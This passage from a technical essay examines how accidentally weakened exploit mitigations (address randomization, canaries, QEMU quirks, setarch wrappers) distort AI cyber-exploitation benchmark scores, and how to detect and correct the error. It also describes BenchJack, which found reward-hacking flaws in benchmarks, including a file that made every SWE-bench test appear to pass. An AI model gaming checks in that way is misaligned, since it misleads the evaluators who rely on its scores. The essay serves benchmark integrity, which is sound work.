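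The kernel's randomization was probably on, although the 429 failures don't show this. Lee and Brumley attribute those failures to the grader's own changing values, and their example of a hard-coded address, 0x12345678, looks like a guess. The scores are better evidence. In the main runs, seven of the nine models earned no credit for any step in the group that includes the three leaks. Agents often hard-coded addresses, so if library addresses had been fixed, at least one of these models would probably have earned credit by pasting one in. A log of the personality flags would confirm whether randomization was on.

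Such a log would have to come from outside the agent's account. ExploitBench marks the V8 process so that unprivileged programs can't inspect it, which is a sensible precaution but also blocks an unprivileged check. The grader already starts each build three times per submission, so 300 submissions would give addresses from 900 starts. That is enough for a better-than-even chance of seeing a repeated address if the addresses have 19 bits of randomness.

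The all-rounds rule also gives too little credit to unreliable exploits, a drawback Lee and Brumley accept. An exploit that has to guess four bits works once in 16 attempts but passes three rounds only once in 4,096. The same exploit would probably succeed in ExploitGym, where an agent can attack repeatedly and needs to capture the secret string only once. The two benchmarks' scores can therefore differ even if neither benchmark has lost a protection.

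### Would BenchJack find these faults?

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an AI system that audits benchmarks for reward hacking, meaning ways to get a high score without doing the task. BenchJack works out how a benchmark calculates its scores, then searches for eight classes of flaw, including poor separation between the agent and the grader, answers that the agent can read, and unnecessary permissions. It then writes a working cheat to prove that the flaws matter.

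BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs, a short file added to the project made every test appear to pass.

BenchJack would probably miss a weakened mitigation, though. None of the ten benchmarks tests memory exploitation, and none of the 30 questions in BenchJack's accompanying checklist covers exploit mitigations. BenchJack also looks for scores that an agent can get without doing the work, whereas an agent facing fixed addresses still has to exploit a real bug, even if doing so is easier than the designers think.

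Another obstacle is that BenchJack examines a copy of the benchmark in its own Docker container, with all capabilities removed. It would not be running on the host where randomize_va_space was left at 0, or in the cluster that lacked the system-call filter. It also relies heavily on reading code and configuration files to find flaws. It might notice a setarch command in a launch script, but it would have no particular reason to report it.

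Some of the checklist would help indirectly. Designers who follow it would not run agents as root or give them access to Docker's control socket, and they would review permissions for each task. This would remove many of the privileged containers that can change the host's setting.

The checklist's most useful idea here is the null agent, which submits empty answers to every task. If it scores above zero, the scoring is broken. An exploitation benchmark could include a similar control: a submission that takes a library address recorded during an earlier run of the target and reports it as newly leaked. If this submission passes, the benchmark is giving credit for defeating randomization that isn't there. The designers can learn this without identifying which tool removed the randomization.

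### Symptoms and when to stop

A failed check often doesn't show what is wrong. The table lists the most likely causes and how to confirm each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses repeat and randomize_va_space is 0 | Another job, a privileged container or a boot setting changed the host | Read the value on the host, then search its configuration files and job logs |
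| Addresses repeat, the setting is 2 and personality shows 00040000 | A setarch wrapper, a debugger or a sanitizer's restart | Read the personality of each parent process until the flag disappears |
| Addresses repeat but the setting and flags are normal | User-mode emulation, a forking server or a snapshot | See where /proc/PID/exe leads, then restart the listening process from scratch |
| Addresses repeat on some starts only | Two jobs changing one host's setting, or a sanitizer's restart | Log the setting and the flags at every start |
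| The heap always begins directly after the program's data | randomize_va_space is 1 | Read the setting |
| A large library's address always ends in 21 zero bits | Alignment to 2 MB | Compare it with a library smaller than 2 MB |
| The stack or heap is executable | An old file header, a library that needs an executable stack, or an inherited flag | Look for 00400000 in personality, then read the headers of the program and each library |
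| The map shows non-executable data, but the test program runs code there | QEMU older than 7.2 | Run the registered QEMU binary with --version |
| The canary repeats | A forking server, a snapshot, a QEMU seed or QEMU older than 4.1 | Look for QEMU_RAND_SEED, then start two new copies in the same second |
| The kernel's address is the same on every boot | nokaslr, or a monitor that boots an uncompressed kernel | Read the boot options and the monitor's launch command |
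| An exploit works in gdb but misses the target | gdb turned off randomization for the agent's copy only | Repeat the exploit on a copy outside gdb |

The last symptom isn't a fault in the target, so it is no reason to stop a run.

The harness should compare each result with the settings the designers declared, rather than with a fixed standard of safety. ExploitGym's main experiments, for example, ran with some defenses deliberately turned off. If a run is meant to have address randomization off, randomized addresses in the target are a fault.

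The run should stop before the agent starts if any check fails, returns nothing, or gives a result that doesn't match the declared settings. The run can go ahead with reduced but working randomization, such as 19 bits for a large library, if the designers record the figure and didn't promise more, since many ordinary servers have the same reduction.

The harness must also repeat the check during the run, because it may restart the target many times. Reading the setting and the flags takes milliseconds, so the harness can do it at every start and run the full comparison of addresses only at the beginning and end. If a later start fails the check, the harness should stop the agent, keep the logs, and mark the result as invalid until someone can re-score it. It shouldn't fix the setting and continue, because the agent may already have learned something from the weakened copy.

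## How much accidental weakening distorts results

When a check fails partway through a run, the score is wrong by an unknown amount. To measure the error directly, the designers would have to repair the targets, repeat the run and compare the two scores. ExploitGym and CyberBinGym instead changed the protections on purpose and compared the scores. Their results give a rough upper limit on the effect of an accident, because most accidents remove less protection than these experiments did.

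### ExploitGym with its defenses off and on

Wang and colleagues first gave each agent one two-hour attempt at each of the 898 tasks, with the defenses off. They then turned the defenses on and had each agent retry the tasks it had solved. The table shows the number of successes with the defenses off and on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520 tasks) | V8 (185 tasks) | Linux kernel (193 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
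| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| All models | 246 → 37 | 87 → 20 | 36 → 12 |

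Only 69 of the 369 successes (19%) survived, where a task counts once for each model that solved it. The survival rate was 15% for ordinary programs, 23% for V8 and 33% for the kernel.

The defenses also widened the gaps between models. Mythos Preview solved 1.3 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 with defenses off and 2.1 times as many with them on. Four of the seven models solved no tasks with defenses on.

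ExploitBench, which leaves V8's protections on, shows an even wider gap between models. Mythos Preview got its own code to run on 18 of the 41 bugs. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 did so on none, though it succeeded on one when it used OpenAI's Codex tool. The two benchmarks' totals aren't comparable, partly because ExploitBench gives the agent the patch that fixed the bug and ExploitGym normally doesn't. But both sets of results suggest that models look more alike when protections are missing. Lee and Brumley argue that turning off deployed protections changes which capability a test measures, and these results support that claim.

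### What an accident would remove

For ordinary programs, ExploitGym's "off" setting removed address randomization, PIE and stack canaries together. Most of the accidents described in earlier sections remove only randomization and leave the canaries working. The canary alone may have caused some of the 82 task losses that Mythos Preview had with mitigations on, and accidentally disabling randomization wouldn't make those tasks solvable again.

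The V8 figures have the same problem. The two defenses there were address randomization and the V8 heap sandbox, which confines the damage from a V8 bug to one region of memory. Developers turn the sandbox on or off when they build V8, so no container or debugger setting can remove it by accident. In one case study, GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 bug with the defenses off and failed with them on. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to both defenses, so removing only one might not have been enough for the exploit to work again.

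The kernel tasks combined KASLR with limits on user namespaces. A monitor that boots an uncompressed kernel would remove KASLR but leave the namespace limits in place.

A few accidents could distort results more than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues don't list non-executable memory among the defenses they toggled, so their results don't show how large the effect of losing it could be. A target running under an old version of QEMU could lose both that protection and its randomized addresses.

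ExploitGym can switch each defense on or off separately, so its developers could answer much of this question by rerunning the 107 tasks that Mythos Preview solved, this time with randomization off and canaries on. The result would show how much accidentally disabling randomization could reverse the drop from 107 solved tasks to 25.

### How often a success repeats when nothing changes

Another drawback of repeating only the successes is that the count would probably fall even if the researchers changed nothing. An agent that solves a task once may fail the next time for reasons unrelated to protections, such as following a bad lead early on, and no failed task is retried to offset these losses.

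CyberBinGym's hardening experiment shows how much accidental weakening could distort results. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt 20 programs that Codex, running GPT-5.6, had already exploited. They added the protections described earlier, along with full RELRO, which makes a table of library addresses read-only after the program starts, and Fortify, which adds length checks to common copying functions. Codex exploited two of the 20 rebuilt programs, a drop of 90%.

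In a separate experiment, the researchers had Codex attempt each of 20 unhardened tasks three times. It exploited 11.7% of the tasks with one attempt, 20% with two and 25% with three. These figures are only possible if Codex solved two tasks twice, three tasks once and the other 15 never. Each of the seven successes can be compared with the other two attempts at the same task. In those 14 comparisons, the other attempt also succeeded only four times (29%).

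At that rate, rerunning the 20 successful tasks without hardening would have produced about six successes. The hardening may therefore have cut the number from about six to two, rather than from 20 to two. Even if hardening had no effect, two or fewer successes would occur about 5% of the time.

The 29% is very rough because it comes from seven successes, and the tasks behind it may have been easier or harder than the 20 in the hardening experiment. But a second result also suggests that chance played a large role. Codex found a valid crash in 18 of the 20 programs in the first run and in only 15 after hardening. The test for a valid crash uses separate builds of the program, so hardening should have had little direct effect on this count. Wijayadi and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardening.

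Repeating the same 20 tasks without hardening would have provided a control group for roughly $830, based on the original average of about $42 per task.

Mythos Preview is probably more consistent than Codex was here. On the 18 ExploitBench bugs where it got its own code to run, it typically did so in two of its three attempts. Even so, some of its 82 losses in ExploitGym were probably due to bad luck.

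The "on" figures may also be too low. Agents were not retested with defenses on for tasks they had failed with defenses off, although they might have solved a few of them. ExploitGym also counts an exploit only if it uses the intended bug. With defenses off, Mythos Preview captured the secret string on 226 tasks but got credit for 157. If an agent switched to an easier bug because the intended one was too hard to exploit with defenses on, its attempt would have counted as a failure.

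For one of the two hardened programs that Codex exploited, diagnostic output revealed memory addresses to the agent. Wijayadi and colleagues acknowledge that what their harness exposed is relevant to the result. If a real service kept that output private, address randomization might stop the exploit. With only two successes, the exposed output could account for half of Codex's score on hardened programs.

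### When a tenth of the targets are unprotected

Suppose a test is meant to have protections on, but a fraction f of its targets have lost them. If "on" is the number of successes with protections and "off" is the number without, the expected score is:

(1 − f) × on + f × off

If a tenth of the targets are unprotected, Mythos Preview's score on ordinary programs rises from 25 to 33.2 (0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 107), which is 33% too high. GPT-5.5's score rises from 10 to 16.1, or 61%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rises from 0 to 1.2.

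| Share of targets unprotected | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 25.8 | 10.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 29.1 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 33.2 | 16.1 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 45.5 | 25.3 | 11 | 3 |
| All | 107 | 71 | 38 | 12 |

The relative error is f × (off/on − 1), where f is the unprotected share, so it is largest for models that depend most on missing protections. To keep the error below 10%, f would have to stay under about 3% for Mythos Preview, 1.6% for GPT-5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.4. The same faults can therefore leave a test accurate enough for one model but misleading for another.

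The effect on comparisons between models depends on whether people use the difference between scores or their ratio. With a tenth of the targets unprotected, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 grows from 15 tasks to 17, but the ratio of their scores falls from 2.5 to 2.1.

The distortion is worse if the faults affect only one model's runs. Different groups may test different models on their own machines, as happened with ExploitGym, where Anthropic helped to run two of its own models. If a quarter of GPT-5.5's targets were unprotected and all of Mythos Preview's were protected, the two models would appear equal, at about 25 tasks each. There is no sign of such a difference in ExploitGym.

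The effect is mostly smaller in the other two groups of tasks, V8 and the kernel. If a tenth of targets were unprotected, Mythos Preview's score would rise from 17 to 19.1 on V8 and from 3 to 3.9 on the kernel. GPT-5.5's score would rise from 3 to 5.4 on V8 and from 8 to 9.4 on the kernel.

A score of zero needs particular care, because a safety decision may depend on whether a model can defeat standard protections at all. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 12 ordinary-program tasks with protections off and none with them on. If each of those 12 targets had a 10% chance of being accidentally unprotected, and the model solved every unprotected one again, the chance of at least one false success would be 72%. If it solved them again only half the time, the chance would still be 46%. A false success would look as if the model had beaten address randomization for the first time.

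### Why the true error could be smaller or less even

The calculation treats every accident as a complete loss of the protections that the researchers switched. If an accident restores only a share s of the lost successes, because the canaries still work, the expected score is:

on + f × s × (off − on)

If s is one half and a tenth of the targets are affected, Mythos Preview would score 29.1 instead of 33.2. The published ExploitGym figures don't include s.

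Chance variation also makes the error smaller. If only half of Mythos Preview's 107 successes would repeat with protections off, "off" should be about 54, and the expected score in the repeat would be 27.9, which is 12% too high instead of 33%. The 33% is therefore better read as a high estimate than a typical one.

The effect of a missing defense also depends on whether the agent believes it is on. In ExploitGym, agents receive the script that launches the target, so they can learn which defenses are supposed to be on. Given a script for a protected target, an agent may spend an hour working around randomization that isn't there. It may also give up without attacking, in which case the missing protection doesn't help it. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a bug wasn't exploitable.

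The formula also gives only an average. If each target independently has a 10% chance of being unprotected, Mythos Preview's score would usually be within about three tasks of 33. But most of the faults in earlier sections, such as a setarch wrapper in a shared launch script, affect many targets at once. If one evaluation in ten has such a script, the other nine will show about 25 successes and that one may show more than 100. Repeating it with the same script would produce the same inflated score, which could easily be mistaken for confirmation.

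### Scores that come out too low

Accidental weakening can also lower a score, for example when gdb turns off randomization for the agent's copy of the program but not for the target. The effect depends on which mitigations are active in each.

| Agent's copy | Target | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | None |
| Weakened | Protected | Too low, because an exploit that works in the workspace can fail on the target |
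| Protected | Weakened | Too high, though less so if the agent prepares for protections that are missing |
| Weakened | Weakened | Too high, because the agent can practice on the same easy conditions |

At worst, a mismatch makes an agent fail every task it would otherwise have solved. For Mythos Preview on protected programs, that would mean 25 fewer solved tasks, while a complete loss of protection could add 82. In practice, an agent that notices the mismatch loses only some time.

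Whether lost time matters depends on the time limit. In ExploitGym, successful attempts by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 took 55 and 50 minutes on average, well under the two-hour limit. An agent that lost 20 minutes during a typical successful attempt would still have finished in time. But the two models ran out of time on roughly a quarter to a third of all tasks, and some of those attempts might have succeeded with 20 more minutes.

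Wasted time probably lowers a strong model's score more than a weak one's. Wang and colleagues also ran two models with a six-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 successes, so wasted time would have little effect on its score. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Both kinds of distortion can therefore make a weak model look closer to a strong one, because missing protections on the target help the weak model proportionally more and a mismatched workspace may hurt the strong model more.

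A test can have both faults at once. Suppose a tenth of the targets are unprotected, which adds about eight successes to Mythos Preview's score, and mismatched workspaces remove eight others. The total would still be the correct 25, but about a third of the tasks counted in it would be the wrong ones. Any conclusion about which bugs or protections are hardest for the model would be unreliable.

### Replaying exploits, then re-running the agent

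If designers find that a target was weakened, they can start correcting the score by repairing the target and rerunning the saved exploits that worked. The reruns take little compute because they need no AI model. Any exploit that still succeeds counts as a valid success, provided that the original checks for cheating still apply.

To measure the distortion, researchers need to have kept the right files. CyberBinGym keeps the submitted exploits and the agents' transcripts. ExploitBench has published its containers and the transcripts for the publicly available models. It also pins its software packages to fixed dates so that a later rebuild produces the same environment, but pinning doesn't record the host's kernel settings. Anyone repairing a target would also need a log of those.

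A replay must give the exploit the same opportunities the agent had. If the agent could reconnect 100 times, a single replay of an exploit that relies on some guessing may fail only by chance. An exploit that works once in 16 attempts on average needs 47 attempts for a 95% chance of success.

An agent whose exploit fails the replay might still have been able to beat the protected target. It wrote the exploit for the target it was given, and if addresses never changed there, it had no reason to deal with randomization. ExploitGym ran the agents again instead of replaying their old exploits, which gave the agents a chance to adapt. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the 69 surviving successes to agents that changed their approach, so replaying the original exploits would probably have left fewer.

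Test designers should run the agent again on each task whose exploit failed the replay, with the original time limit and no memory of the earlier attempt. Suppose a model has 30 recorded successes, six of them against unprotected targets according to the logs. Two of those six exploits pass the replay, and the agent solves one of the other four tasks in a new attempt. The corrected score is 24 + 2 + 1 = 27, whereas replay alone would have given 26.

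The agent may also fail a new attempt by chance. Rerunning it on some of the tasks it solved without help from the weakened protections shows how often that happens. If it solves only half of those again, its failure on three of the four doubtful tasks is weak evidence that the protections stopped it. The designers should then report a range, here from 27 to 30, or run several more attempts at each of those three tasks.

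If the target was too weak, the designers can usually keep the agent's failures and rerun only its successes, because an agent that couldn't exploit the target without protections would rarely have done so with them. If the workspace was mismatched, they need to rerun the failures but can keep the successes, since those exploits worked against the real target.

That makes the second kind of fault much more expensive to correct. GPT-5.5 failed 778 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, at an average cost of about $35 per task across the benchmark. Repeating every failure would cost around $28,000, compared with about $2,800 for all 120 successes. The second figure uses the average cost of a successful attempt, though attempts against protected targets might take longer. If most failed attempts never produced a working exploit on the agent's own copy, the designers could save money by searching the transcripts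 for the ones that did and repeating only those.

### The UK institute's setup error

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, disclosed a different kind of accident in its test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. A setup error had given the models extra access at the start, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

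This error had a similar effect on the measurement to losing an exploit mitigation, because it made the task easier than its designers intended and the score alone didn't reveal it. No mitigation was lost, however, so the case isn't evidence of how often mitigations fail. Such errors do occur in important tests by experienced evaluators. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network went through threat modeling and a security design review.

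GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which would normally imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. But that calculation accounts only for chance. If the same error was present in every run, such as a setarch wrapper in a shared launch script, more runs would have made the estimate more precise without making it more accurate.

If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access when it failed, that access wasn't enough by itself to make the network easy, and the difference between the models is probably real. It is still uncertain how often the Astra models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. A replay here would check whether each successful attack still works without the extra access, and a re-run would start the models again with the correct setup. Thesis9 puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at an estimated $50, so computing costs would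 hardly be an obstacle.

GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI kept this fault out of the score too, reporting that the model succeeded in "every completed run" rather than counting the 12th as a failure. Exploitation benchmarks could likewise exclude runs with a weakened target until someone repeats them.

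### What changes with newer models

The ExploitGym figures come from models current in spring 2026, and newer models are much stronger. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.5 had run its own code on at most one bug.

Accidental weakening can't inflate a score that is already perfect on protected targets. The "on" and "off" terms in the formula are then equal, so the error is zero. This holds only if the targets were properly protected, which can't be confirmed from the score alone because weakened targets could produce the same score.

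Weakening still matters on harder tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, Elite. A single weakened target could change that result, and a first success there would attract far more attention than one more among the easy challenges. Evaluators should therefore check the target's protections most carefully when a model solves a challenge that no model has solved before.
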